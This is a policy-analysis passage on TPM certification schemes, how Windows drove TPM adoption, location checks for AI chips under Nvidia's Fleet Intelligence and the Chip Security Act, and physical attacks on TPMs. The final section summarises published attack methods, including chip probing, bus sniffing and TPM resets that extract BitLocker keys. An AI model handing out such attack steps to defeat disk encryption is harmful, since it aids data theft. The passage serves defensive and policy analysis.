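A buyer who can't take a chip apart may still trust it if an independent laboratory has examined it. Makers of discrete TPMs often seek three certifications for the same chip, and normally pay for all of them. The TCG certifies that the chip follows the TPM specification, a Common Criteria certificate covers how well it resists attack, and a FIPS 140 certificate covers its cryptography. STMicroelectronics (ST), a European chipmaker, lists all three for its ST33KTPM.

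### Three certifications for one chip

The Trusted Computing Group's (TCG's) certification programme mainly tests compatibility. The maker runs the TCG's automated test suite on its own chip and submits the results. The TCG confirms that the results show a pass, but it does not check how the maker ran the tests. Its public list of chips that pass, *TPM Certified Products*, carries a notice that the group does not test products itself. The TCG leaves the security evaluation to others by requiring a chip to have a Common Criteria certificate as well before it can complete the programme.

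To get a Common Criteria certificate, the maker first writes a security target, which describes the product and lists the claims a laboratory will check. A TPM maker can take most of these claims from the TCG's protection profile, a common set of requirements for this kind of chip. The maker then chooses a licensed laboratory and pays it to examine the design, source code, user guides and development process, run tests, and try to break the product. A government agency reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The security target and a certification report become public, but the laboratory's detailed technical report does not. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and the time at months or even years.

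FIPS 140 certification covers only the part of a product that performs cryptography. A laboratory tests that part and sends its report to a validation programme at NIST, the US standards institute, which reviews it and issues the certificate. The tests cover approved algorithms, key handling, random numbers, self-tests and physical protection, at four security levels. They do not check whether a TPM's record of a computer's software is accurate. NIST publishes the certificate and a short security policy that describes the tested module.

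A FIPS certificate can lose much of its value without any change to the chip. FIPS 140-3, which took effect in 2019, requires makers to document their source of randomness and, at higher levels, adds tests against side-channel attacks, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*. NIST let federal agencies put FIPS 140-2 modules into new systems until 21 September 2026, after which the modules' certificates were to move to a "Historical List". AMP's *FIPS 140-2 Expiration* explains that agencies can keep using the modules in existing systems if their own rules allow it.

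STMicroelectronics sold its earlier ST33 TPMs with FIPS 140-2 certificates, while the ST33KTPM meets FIPS 140-3. An agency that needs a currently validated TPM for a new PC can no longer rely on an older chip's FIPS 140-2 certificate, even though the chip itself has not become weaker since August.

### Reading a certificate

In March 2025, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI certified one of ST's TPMs. Most of the one-page certificate sets limits on what it covers (ANSSI, 2025).

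| Entry on the certificate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ST33KTPM2XSPI and ST33KTPM2X, TPM firmware 9.512 | The certificate covers these chips with this firmware version only |
| Developer and sponsor: STMicroelectronics | ST designed the chip and also commissioned the evaluation |
| Evaluation centre: Thales / CNES | This laboratory did the testing |
| Common Criteria 3.1, revision 5 | The laboratory followed this edition of the rules |
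| EAL4 augmented | The laboratory did everything that level 4 of 7 requires, and more |
| ALC_DVS.2 | It judged whether security was sufficient at the sites where ST develops and makes the chip |
| ALC_FLR.1 | ST has a basic procedure for correcting flaws |
| AVA_VAN.5 | The laboratory looked for weaknesses that a highly capable attacker could exploit |
| Protection profile version 1.3 | The chip meets the TCG's requirements of September 2021 |
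| Valid for five years from signature | The certificate expires in March 2030 |

The evaluation assurance level (EAL), unlike the AVA_VAN grade, indicates how much of the design the laboratory examined and how thoroughly. At EAL4, the laboratory receives the chip's internal design, its source code, and a complete description of its interfaces.

The AVA_VAN grade, from 1 to 5, indicates the strongest attacker that the laboratory considered. Evaluators judge how hard an attack is by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. EAL4 normally includes AVA_VAN.3. The TCG's profile raises this to AVA_VAN.4, for attackers of "moderate" potential, and ST went further, to AVA_VAN.5, for "high" potential.

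Advertisements usually shorten the full rating to "EAL4+", where the plus sign means only that the laboratory checked something beyond what EAL4 requires. BSI (2026), Germany's federal cybersecurity office, certified two TPMs from Infineon, a German chipmaker, at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.4. Infineon and ST can both advertise EAL4+, although the laboratories that evaluated their chips assumed attackers of different strength.

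New firmware needs a new certificate. ANSSI issued a separate report, *Rapport de certification / Certification report EUCC-3090-2026-64* (2026), for ST's next certified version of the same chips, firmware 9.528, 16 months after the first report. The requirements can also change while the firmware stays the same. BSI (2023) certified four firmware versions of Infineon's SLB9672 as conforming to the TCG's profile. BSI (2025) issued a new certificate for those four versions with the same EAL and AVA_VAN grades but listed profile conformance as "None", a difference that a buyer who looked only for EAL4+ would have missed.

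Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes a certificate as a narrow claim about one version of a product in one configuration. A laboratory examined that version against the requirements in its security target, and a national agency reviewed the work. The certificate does not cover the next version, other settings or functions outside the chosen boundary, and it does not mean the product has no vulnerabilities.

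### What the TPM profile covers

Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025) includes the TPM's hardware, firmware and user guides in the evaluation boundary. It lists sixteen threats, including a hostile user who physically interferes with the chip and an attacker who learns secrets from the chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing.

The chip must resist probing and manipulation. It must also shut down if it detects a physical attack or abnormal operating conditions. This helps against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to cause an error they can exploit. The requirements have become much stricter since the first TPMs, whose designers did not aim for this kind of protection, as Safford acknowledged.

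The profile still gives the maker some choice about physical attacks. The maker can list further kinds of tampering that its chip resists, or leave that entry empty. It can also stay at the required moderate grade or, like ST, seek a higher one.

A remote verifier also depends on several things outside the boundary:

- **Measurements.** The PC's start-up code has to send true hashes, because even a certified TPM can't detect false ones.
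- **Privileged commands.** The PC has to tell the TPM which commands come from trusted code, and prevent ordinary software from posing as trusted.
- **Key certificates.** Whoever certifies the endorsement and attestation keys has to use trustworthy procedures.
- **Traffic on the board.** The TPM must be able to encrypt sensitive data in its commands and replies, but the PC's software has to make use of this.
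- **Set-up.** Somebody has to install and configure the TPM correctly.

The evaluation covers development and manufacturing until the TPM's maker delivers the chip to the PC's maker. It therefore does not cover how the PC's maker wires the chip to the board, or whether an intruder could reset the TPM without restarting the PC.

Later firmware may also be uncertified. The TPM must reject updates that do not come from its maker, but the maker may issue an update that no laboratory has examined. The profile requires only that users learn which version they have and whether it is certified.

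### Why firmware TPMs mostly lack these certificates

Most TPMs with a Common Criteria certificate are discrete chips. A firmware TPM can follow the same specification, but its design makes it much harder to certify against the TCG's profile.

The profile's boundary includes the hardware that runs the TPM. For a firmware TPM, that hardware is part of the PC's main processor or chipset. The laboratory would have to examine that part, its isolation from everything around it, and the sites where the company designs and makes the whole processor. It would also have to consider physical attacks on hardware that the company designed mainly for speed, and on the board's flash memory if the TPM keeps its state there.

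The company would also have to repeat some of this work, because updates to a firmware TPM usually arrive with other firmware for the machine, and a certified version may soon be out of date. Certification would attract few customers, since an uncertified firmware TPM is enough to run Windows 11. FIPS 140 suits these designs better because a company can limit the evaluation to the cryptographic part, and the lowest level requires little physical protection.

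A governance feature inside an AI chip would resemble a firmware TPM in most of these respects. Its maker could reduce the work by putting the keys and the most sensitive functions in a small, hardened block that stays the same from one chip to the next. ST's AVA_VAN.5 certificate shows that a small security chip can reach the highest grade. Reaching that grade would be far harder for an entire AI processor.

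### Whether certification works

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure how certified products fare in use. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their software matched product names and versions with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known security flaws. It found at least one flaw for 362 products, or about 7% of the total.

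Of the matched flaws, 59% became public after certification. This is less serious than it sounds, because researchers keep looking for flaws for as long as people use a product. The other 41% were already public when the agency issued the certificate. Some makers had probably patched them in the certified version, but the published documents do not show which patches a product contains.

The study also tested whether stricter evaluations are associated with safer products, using Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which ranges from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. The correlation was −0.28 between the EAL and the average severity of a product's flaws, so products with a higher EAL tended to have less severe flaws. It was −0.02 between the EAL and the number of flaws, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. The correlations were slightly stronger for the AVA_VAN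 grade, at −0.34 for severity and −0.08 for number.

Janovsky and colleagues call the correlations with severity strong, which seems overstated. The square of −0.28 is about 0.08, so differences in EAL account for only about 8% of the variation in the severity rankings. The study also can't show that the evaluation caused the difference in severity. Makers may seek high grades mainly for simpler products, or for products that outside researchers find harder to obtain and study.

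The statistics are least informative about chips like the TPM. Janovsky and colleagues left smart cards, which are closely related to the TPM, out of the analysis because the smart card industry rarely reports flaws to the public database. They found only two distinct flaws in smart cards, which affected 23 certificates. Across all products, they could match only 13% of certificates to any product entry in the database. In a sample of 100 matched certificates, 89% of the matches were correct. A product with no recorded flaw may therefore be secure or just missing from the records.

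Some of the counted flaws may also lie outside what the laboratory examined. Counting them is unfair to the laboratory, but buyers expect certification to cover them, and makers can exploit the difference between that expectation and the actual evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues mention a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network connection, which is the most obvious way to attack such a camera.

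The maker also chooses and pays the laboratory, so a strict laboratory may lose business to a lenient one. Janovsky and colleagues argue that this gives laboratories an incentive to pass products that should fail. Even a laboratory that resists this pressure may miss an attack, and researchers have recovered private keys from TPMs that already had high-level certificates.

### How evaluations fail

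Patel evaluated network and server products at an American commercial laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and later sorted the failures of Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes. The classes draw on public records and one person's experience under one national scheme, and Patel makes no claim about how often each failure occurs. The last column of this table applies each class to an AI chip.

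| Patel's class | What goes wrong | Possible example on an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The boundary is too wide to evaluate or leaves out what matters | The certificate covers the signing key but not the operation counter |
| Profile conformance | The product lacks something its profile demands | The chip has no protected memory for used licence numbers |
| Requirement coverage | The product behaves differently from its documents | The counter misses a new number format |
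| Evidence | Nobody can reconstruct why a test passed | The records do not show why the chip refused a licence |
| Cryptography | The maker relies on parts it did not build and can't document | Another company designed the random number generator |
| Functional testing | The laboratory tests least where testing is hardest | It tests one chip but not a cluster of thousands |
| Vulnerability analysis | The search for attacks is short and limited | The laboratory never tries the attack that an owner later uses |
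| Guidance | The instructions do not lead to the certified configuration | A data centre leaves a debugging function switched on |
| Drift | The product changes after certification | An urgent update replaces the certified firmware |

Patel traces seven of these problems to decisions the maker controls, often made long before the evaluation. For example, a maker may copy claims from an older product's documents, so that the security target lists twelve encryption options when the product offers nine. The maker could catch this in advance by running the published tests on its own product. Limited vulnerability analysis and drift come instead from the Common Criteria model, in which a laboratory has a limited time to examine one fixed version.

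Several of the failures arise because a refusal is harder to test than a success. The laboratory has to create the condition that the product should refuse, check that it refused for the right reason, and record the evidence. If an AI chip slows down after receiving an altered licence, it may have rejected the signature or crashed. Patel recommends that products report why they refused a request and offer a supported way to trigger failures.

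That advice creates a problem for a governance chip, because an owner could use the same functions to look for weaknesses. The maker could remove them before sale, but then the laboratory would have tested a different version from the one customers receive. It might be better to leave the error reports in and make sure the functions for triggering failures can't reveal a key or renew a licence.

### Certifying a governance feature

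A certificate for an AI chip is useful to a regulator only if the certification boundary contains everything in the chip that the governance claim depends on. If it contained only the block that signs reports, that block could work correctly and still sign a false operation count from an uncertified counter. Each feature needs a different boundary, and others still have to check whatever the claim depends on outside the chip.

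| Feature | What the boundary must contain | What still needs checking elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The private key and any hardware or firmware that can use it | The landmark servers and the list of genuine keys |
| Operation count | The counter, the circuits that feed it and the memory that keeps the total | Whether the developer has reported all its chips |
| Operating licence | The signature check, the meter, the record of used licences and the circuit that slows the chip | The authority's protection of its signing key |

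The maker has a commercial reason to draw a smaller boundary, so a law or a protection profile should set it. Common Criteria certificates can build on one another, so the laboratory does not have to evaluate everything at once. A smart card's certificate, for example, can refer to an earlier one for the chip inside it. An AI chip maker could have a security block certified once, reuse it, and have a laboratory examine its connections to each new processor. The cost would matter little for such expensive chips, but a delay of a year or more could use up much of a chip's time on the market.

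The evaluation also has to assume an attacker as capable as the real one. Janovsky and colleagues cite Shapiro's study of a version of Windows that was certified at EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. An AI chip's evaluation cannot assume this about the chip's owner. The TPM profile's moderate grade might be enough against a cloud company that wants to avoid detection, but an export-control feature has to withstand smugglers and states. It needs at least AVA_VAN.5, which still does not cover attackers whose resources exceed the "high" category.

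A rule that required only "Common Criteria certification" could produce a much weaker result. The American scheme no longer grades products by evaluation assurance level (EAL). It tests each one against the exact profile for its category, and Patel reports that the vulnerability analysis consists of a search for publicly known flaws and tests against an attacker of basic ability. The rule therefore has to name both the profile and the vulnerability analysis grade (AVA_VAN).

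AI chips could handle drift from their certified configuration better than most certified products, because they could attest to their firmware. Patel suggests that products have a command that reports whether they are in their certified configuration. A regulator could go further by keeping a list of certified firmware versions and comparing each chip's signed report with it. The regulator would then know which chips had moved to an uncertified version, and could allow a grace period for urgent security updates.

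A certificate will not settle a dispute between rival states unless both trust the laboratory and the agency behind it. More than thirty countries have agreed to recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, but only up to a certain level of evaluation. China, which has insisted on its own certificates for TPMs, would have little reason to accept an American laboratory's confidential report on an American chip. Each side could instead have its own laboratory examine the same design and a random sample of finished chips, but the maker would then have to show a rival state's evaluators its source code and detailed circuit designs.

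## Getting the chip into ordinary machines

Certifying a chip does little good if few machines contain it or if their owners leave it switched off. TPMs were in most business PCs within about three years of the first sales, but another decade passed before Microsoft required them in new home PCs. The reasons for that gap give some idea of how quickly an AI chip feature could spread and who would have to push for it.

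### From business laptops to every new PC

| Date | Step | Machines affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Makers ship TPM 1.1b | Some business PCs |
| 2005–2006 | TPMs become normal in business desktops and laptops | Most new business PCs |
| Late 2006 | BitLocker arrives with Windows Vista | PCs with the two most expensive editions |
| July 2007 | The US Defense Department tells its buyers to get TPM 1.2 or later | The department's new computers |
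| July 2016 | Microsoft requires TPM 2.0, switched on, in new Windows 10 models | New home and business PCs |
| October 2021 | Windows 11 requires TPM 2.0 | Old PCs as well as new ones |

PC makers began fitting TPMs before Windows used them. Some of the companies that helped develop the specification, such as IBM and HP, also sold PCs, and the chip added little to the price of a business machine. But makers often shipped the chip disabled.

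BitLocker gave companies a reason to turn the chip on. If a company lost an encrypted laptop, its customers' data stayed private. The cheaper editions of Vista did not include BitLocker, so home users had no such reason, and most home PCs still had no TPM.

Government purchasing rules responded to a similar worry. In May 2006 a burglar stole equipment holding the records of 26.5 million American veterans from a government employee's home. The following year the Defense Department ordered its staff to encrypt sensitive data on portable devices and required TPMs in new computers where available. The order did nothing to put TPMs in home PCs, and most PC models sold to businesses already had one, so it probably did more to keep manufacturers from dropping the chip than to spread it.

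Microsoft's 2016 rule brought the TPM to ordinary machines. A maker that ignored the rule could not get a new model certified for Windows, and no other operating system would sell as well. The rule also required makers to switch the TPM on before sale, so owners no longer had to know it existed.

The dates suggest, but don't prove, that disk encryption got businesses to use the TPM and that Microsoft's rule got it into everything else. PC makers might eventually have added the chip to home models without being told to, but they had left it out of most home models for more than ten years.

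### Fitted, switched on and used

Werling and colleagues put the number of Windows 11 devices at over one billion in 2026. That is a reasonable guide to how many PCs have a TPM 2.0, although some owners have bypassed Windows 11's check for the chip.

Most of these owners now use the TPM without knowing it. Windows 11 encourages people to sign in with a short PIN and relies on the TPM to limit wrong guesses. Disk encryption, where it is turned on, also works without the owner's attention.

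Far fewer TPMs send reports outside the machine, and a typical home TPM may never sign a quote for an outside party.

Anyone measuring the spread of an AI chip feature should therefore count the chips that have recently returned a valid response. The number of chips sold with the feature will be larger but much less informative.

### What Windows 11 cost the owners of older PCs

Microsoft stopped giving Windows 10 free security updates in October 2025. An owner whose PC did not qualify for Windows 11 could buy another PC, switch to a different operating system, go without updates or pay for them. Microsoft charged $61 for the first year of updates on a business PC and $30 for one year on a home PC, with some free alternatives for home users. The research firm Canalys had estimated in 2023 that the change would turn about 240 million PCs into electronic waste, roughly a fifth of those in use.

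The TPM requirement accounted for only part of this. Windows 11 also requires a processor from an approved list, which excludes most processors made before late 2017, so a PC from 2016 could have a working TPM 2.0 and still fail. Other PCs failed the check only because their firmware TPM was off, and their owners could turn it on in the set-up menu for free.

An AI chip rule that shut out older hardware would cost each owner much more than the Windows 11 rule cost a PC owner, because AI chips are so expensive. Microsoft required TPMs in new PC models five years before it required them for Windows 11, so many PCs already in use could meet the second rule. A government that wants to cover old AI chips could also start with new models and extend the rule later, if it thinks it can wait five years.

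### Why the cheaper kind of TPM won

Microsoft's 2016 rule required a TPM 2.0 but not a separate chip. Intel and AMD already offered firmware TPMs with their processors, so a PC maker could comply without buying an extra part. If a separate chip added $1 to the cost of each PC, a company that sells 50 million PCs a year would save $50 million by leaving it out, and hardly any of its customers would notice.

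Most PC makers moved away from discrete TPMs. Premium laptops kept them for longer. Werling and colleagues suggest this may be because the chips looked more secure on paper or because some buyers had regulations to meet.

Since most certified TPMs are discrete, the share of TPMs in use that are certified has almost certainly fallen as the total has grown. Most home users are no worse off, because a PC that now has an uncertified TPM would probably have had none before. The people who are worse off are those who assume that all billion TPMs are certified.

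TPMs also vary a great deal. *TPMScan* (Svenda et al., 2024) gathered cryptographic keys and performance measurements from 78 TPM versions by six makers, but it does not show how common each version is.

AI chip makers would face the same temptation on a larger scale. If an export rule requires only that a chip can report its location, a maker will probably do this in ordinary firmware, because hardened circuits take design time and chip area. A regulator who wants certified hardware has to require certification from the start. Adding the requirement later would mean telling companies to replace features that complied with the law when they built them.

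### Pluton

Microsoft also tried to put its own security processor, Pluton, into PCs. It had developed the design for the Xbox, where the owner is a likely attacker. In 2020, Microsoft announced that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm would build Pluton into their PC processors. Pluton can store keys for Windows and act as a firmware TPM. Microsoft could then write and update the TPM's code itself instead of relying on each processor company.

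According to Werling and colleagues, Microsoft requires Pluton on every laptop certified as Copilot+, its label for PCs that can run AI software locally. But in July 2026, Microsoft said in its documentation that it was phasing out Pluton's TPM function on AMD and Qualcomm processors. Those PCs will use either the processor company's own firmware TPM or a discrete TPM, as Intel machines with Pluton already did.

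Microsoft made no announcement about the change, so the reason is unclear. Although Microsoft can set conditions for almost every PC in the world, it did not manage to replace three suppliers' TPMs with its own. A government that wanted one governance processor inside every company's AI chips would have to keep its suppliers' cooperation for longer than Microsoft did.

### What could push AI chip makers

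Nvidia's position in AI chips resembles Microsoft's in PC software. Demand for its chips exceeds supply, so customers will accept conditions they would refuse from a weaker supplier. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report that Nvidia won't allocate chips to neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) until they name their customers. It can also take chips back if a data centre is behind schedule.

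On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying the identity and location of its products. The results are intended for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, many more than a laboratory trial would involve but a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no date for the requirement to begin.

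Nvidia had introduced the tool a year earlier for purposes customers might want. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes it as free, open-source software that shows a company where its GPUs are, monitors their health and uses cryptography to check their integrity. Alphabet, Google's parent company, may have gone further for similar reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* repeats a Reuters report, based on two sources, that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft.

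Disk encryption gave honest companies a reason to install the TPM and leave it on. Theft protection and fleet maintenance could do the same for location checks. Smugglers have no use for either, but if nearly all honest owners respond to checks, a regulator has fewer unresponsive chips to investigate.

Big buyers could help in the same way. A handful of American cloud companies buy a large part of the world's AI chips, and if two or three of them asked for a certified feature, a chipmaker might find it simplest to include it in all its chips. The Defense Department never had that much influence over the PC market. But the cloud companies are not the main smuggling risk, and they would need some reason to ask for the feature.

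The American government has a stronger tool in the export licence. Martin reports that under rules issued in November 2026, companies need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely to be transit points. In 2007 the Defense Department controlled only its own purchases, whereas BIS can decide whether a data centre in Malaysia gets any American chips. BIS could make a working location check a condition of the licence.

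A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval. He also worried that the rules would burden honest buyers and harm the reputation of a whole region.

A feature should spread through AI chips faster than the TPM spread through PCs, because sales have been growing so quickly. If sales double every year, the share of all chips ever sold that date from the last *n* years is about

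$$1 - \frac{1}{2^{n}}$$

If AI chip sales keep doubling every year, a feature in every new chip would reach 75% of all AI chips after two years and about 94% after four. PC sales have been roughly flat. If people replace a sixth of their PCs each year, a feature in every new PC would reach only a third of PCs after two years. But AI chip sales may not keep doubling, and the AI chip figures assume that makers put the feature in all their chips from the first day, which PC makers did not do with the TPM.

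### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks by law. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an early draft of the bill that left out consumer hardware, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and put off more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a study.

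The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition, which includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic audits of the buyer's premises would count. The department chooses among the options, so it could comply without requiring anything new in a chip.

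Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a data centre that knew a periodic inspection was coming could move incriminating chips before the inspectors arrived. The objection seems sound, and a regulator could address it by inspecting at random or at very short notice. Rehman also thinks a year is too long, and notes that the original bill had shorter deadlines.

The text covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. An older chip could therefore come under the rule when it legally changes hands, but not if it stays where it is. Smugglers could also get chips without the mechanism by buying them in the United States and not declaring the export, unless makers also put the mechanism in chips they sell there.

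The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The trade associations also wanted proof that the technology worked at global scale before any law required it. CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety lobbying group that supports the bill, replied that this demand was circular, because nobody can test a global deployment without deploying it. It pointed to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 and to Nvidia's own statement that software-based location checks are technically feasible to develop.

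According to Newsroom America's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review in November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, recalled that Nvidia's staff privately responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would impose location checks on a whole class of customers, which it would be unlikely to do if its tool could not report a location. Calling basic checks "infeasible" now looks hard to defend, though "untested" is still partly fair because the 100,000 GPUs under Fleet Intelligence belong to owners who agreed to use it.

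The bill is now due to become part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it along with two other bills on chip exports. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval congressional leaders needed. They expected to release the full text within days, and neither chamber had voted on it by 4 December.

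Scott gave his approval shortly before a hearing where Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified under oath. Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had complied with export controls, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. The bill would shift the policy from reporting to enforcement and reopen the argument over kill switches, which the present bill mostly avoids.

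### How much location checks would achieve

The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It concludes that location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that the checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

CSET compared the available methods on accuracy, security, whether a regulator can verify the result, and how easily the regulator can repeat the method. Timed replies to a central system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, came out best. This combination did better than other ways of locating a chip remotely, inventory software, video inspections, and having owners mail in chips for examination. Inspections alone would become too expensive as the number of chips grew.

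IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates the cost at under $1 million over several years. CSET is less optimistic, calling the cost feasible but "non-trivial". The two are probably not pricing the same thing, since IAPS priced a system that works entirely in software, while CSET's proposal includes inspectors who visit data centres.

Voltgrid News reports CSET's estimate that a chip can be located to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not from the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait. Enforcing an export licence that depended on that border would therefore still require an inspector.

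An accurate location may also reveal little about who benefits from the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The example is good, though Nvidia's deployment makes the article's further argument, that tracking is not feasible at scale, less convincing. BIS has dealt with remote use separately. Faisal's article on neoclouds describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires overseas data centres to have a licence to supply companies based in China with more than a set amount of computing power.

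CSET would make one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That organisation could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. If each successive owner had to report instead, a smuggler would need only one careless or dishonest owner. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. As Nvidia describes it, Fleet Intelligence does not meet that standard, because Nvidia supplies the tool and customers use it to verify their own chips.

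CSET would let companies try different methods first and have BIS decide after a test period whether to require one of them. The one-year limit in the March text leaves little time for this trial and probably not enough to complete a Common Criteria evaluation too. Unless the final law allows more time or Commerce initially relies on inspections, the first mandatory location checks on AI chips will probably run on uncertified firmware or software.

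## Testing against an attacker who holds the machine

The owner of an AI chip can open the server, attach instruments to the board and repeat an attack until it works. Researchers have attacked TPMs this way since at least 2004, usually assuming the attacker is a thief with a stolen laptop. They rarely had to cut into the security chip itself, and most instead attacked the wires, power supply or memory around it at a small fraction of the cost.

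### Inside the chip

In February 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran the small American security firm Flylogic, told a conference near Washington that he had read the secrets out of an Infineon TPM. Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat* (2010) reports that a microscopic wire mesh covered the chip's surface, and that breaking a circuit in the mesh disabled the chip. The chip also encrypted its data everywhere except in the processing core, which can only run readable instructions. Tarnovsky mapped the mesh and bridged its circuits so that he could make tiny holes without disabling the chip. He then placed a needle on the wires leading to the core, where he could read anything the chip stored.

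Tarnovsky bought chips in bulk for pennies apiece and destroyed them while practicing. The work took six months by most accounts and nine according to Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*. Redmond Magazine puts the commercial cost of such a project at about $200,000. Tarnovsky told Wilson that he had spent most of the time learning how to do it. Once he had the method, he could get into another chip of the same type in six or seven hours.

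Infineon said that it had known about this type of attack when it tested the chip, and that independent tests had found that it required too much skill to affect many users (Robertson, 2010, *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked*). A chip can pass a Common Criteria evaluation despite a known attack if the attack is difficult enough. An Infineon vice president added that "you are just attacking one computer". That was a fair answer for laptops, but it is weaker for AI chips because the owner of a data centre may have thousands of identical ones.

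A month after Tarnovsky's talk, a team at a CIA conference claimed to have extracted keys from TPMs without opening the chips. The Intercept's *TPM Vulnerabilities to Power Analysis and An Exposed Exploit to Bitlocker* (2015) reproduces the abstract of the team's talk. A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it handles, so someone who measures it while the chip uses a key may be able to work out the key. The team wrote that it had tried known attacks of this kind on the RSA encryption in TPMs from five manufacturers. It also promised results from measuring electromagnetic signals while the TPM was still on the motherboard, and a new attack that needed only one measurement.

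The abstract names no chips, equipment or success rates, so it can't show that any particular certified TPM failed. *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?* (Schneier, 2015) found little hard information in the documents published with the abstract. The TCG's current protection profile covers attacks of this kind.

If the claim was accurate, this attack is more worrying than Tarnovsky's for anyone who relies on tamper evidence, because measuring a chip from outside need not leave a mark on it. The team also described using a stolen key to change the PCR values that BitLocker had sealed its data against. An attacker could then change the PC's start-up firmware without the user noticing.

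### On the wires

A discrete TPM has to send the disk key across the motherboard to the processor. In BitLocker's default configuration, it does so at every start without asking for a PIN. Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* explains that a thief who records this traffic while the laptop starts can read the key and decrypt the disk. The attack works even though the laptop starts genuine Windows and the TPM works as designed.

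The equipment for reading the wires between a TPM and the processor has become cheap. In *Not Discrete Enough*, Werling and colleagues list a professional instrument for $1,499, a programmable circuit board for $97 and a microcontroller-based method for about $10. The attacker obtains only what crosses the wires, which includes the disk key but not the TPM's private signing keys.

A TPM's certificate gives no protection here, because it doesn't cover whether the PC's software uses the TPM's encryption.

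Microsoft recommends adding a PIN, so that the TPM doesn't release the key to whoever turns the machine on. Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) point out in *faulTPM* that this is impractical for servers, because somebody would have to be there at every restart, including those for routine security updates. The problem is worse for an AI chip that reports on its owner, because the owner is the attacker and would know the PIN.

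### Resetting the TPM alone

A TPM's record of start-up can be trusted only if its registers never return to zero while the computer is running. In July 2004, Bernhard Kauer found that software could reset a version 1.1 TPM without restarting the PC. More than twenty years later, Werling and colleagues used a cable to reset the Infineon TPM 2.0 chips in two running Windows 11 PCs, either by triggering the reset or by interrupting the TPM's power. One PC was a Lenovo laptop and the other was a desktop with an ASRock motherboard.

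The attacker first starts the PC with their own operating system. The TPM records this correctly and would not release the disk key. After the reset, the registers are back at zero but the attacker's system is still running. It can now send the TPM the measurements that a normal Windows start would have produced, just as someone who knew the approved measurements 12 and 45 in the toy example could take an empty register to 81. The Windows measurements aren't secret. Most are in the PC's own event log, and the researchers used a certificate that Microsoft publishes to work out the one that differed.

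The attack extracted the disk keys from both PCs after less than ten minutes of physical access, using cables that cost $5 at most. Some boards may link the TPM's reset to the whole machine's, which would prevent the attack. A PIN would also have stopped it. Werling and colleagues cite work from 2024 that reset discrete TPMs through software alone.

They considered several other defences and found them weak:

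- Encrypting the traffic doesn't help, because the attacker's operating system can open its own encrypted session with the TPM.
- A firmware password is meant to stop people from starting another operating system, but someone with access to the motherboard can often clear it.
- Hiding the event log and register values would slow the attacker down, but remote attestation needs both.

The TPM followed its specification throughout, and its certificate did not cover access to the reset line.

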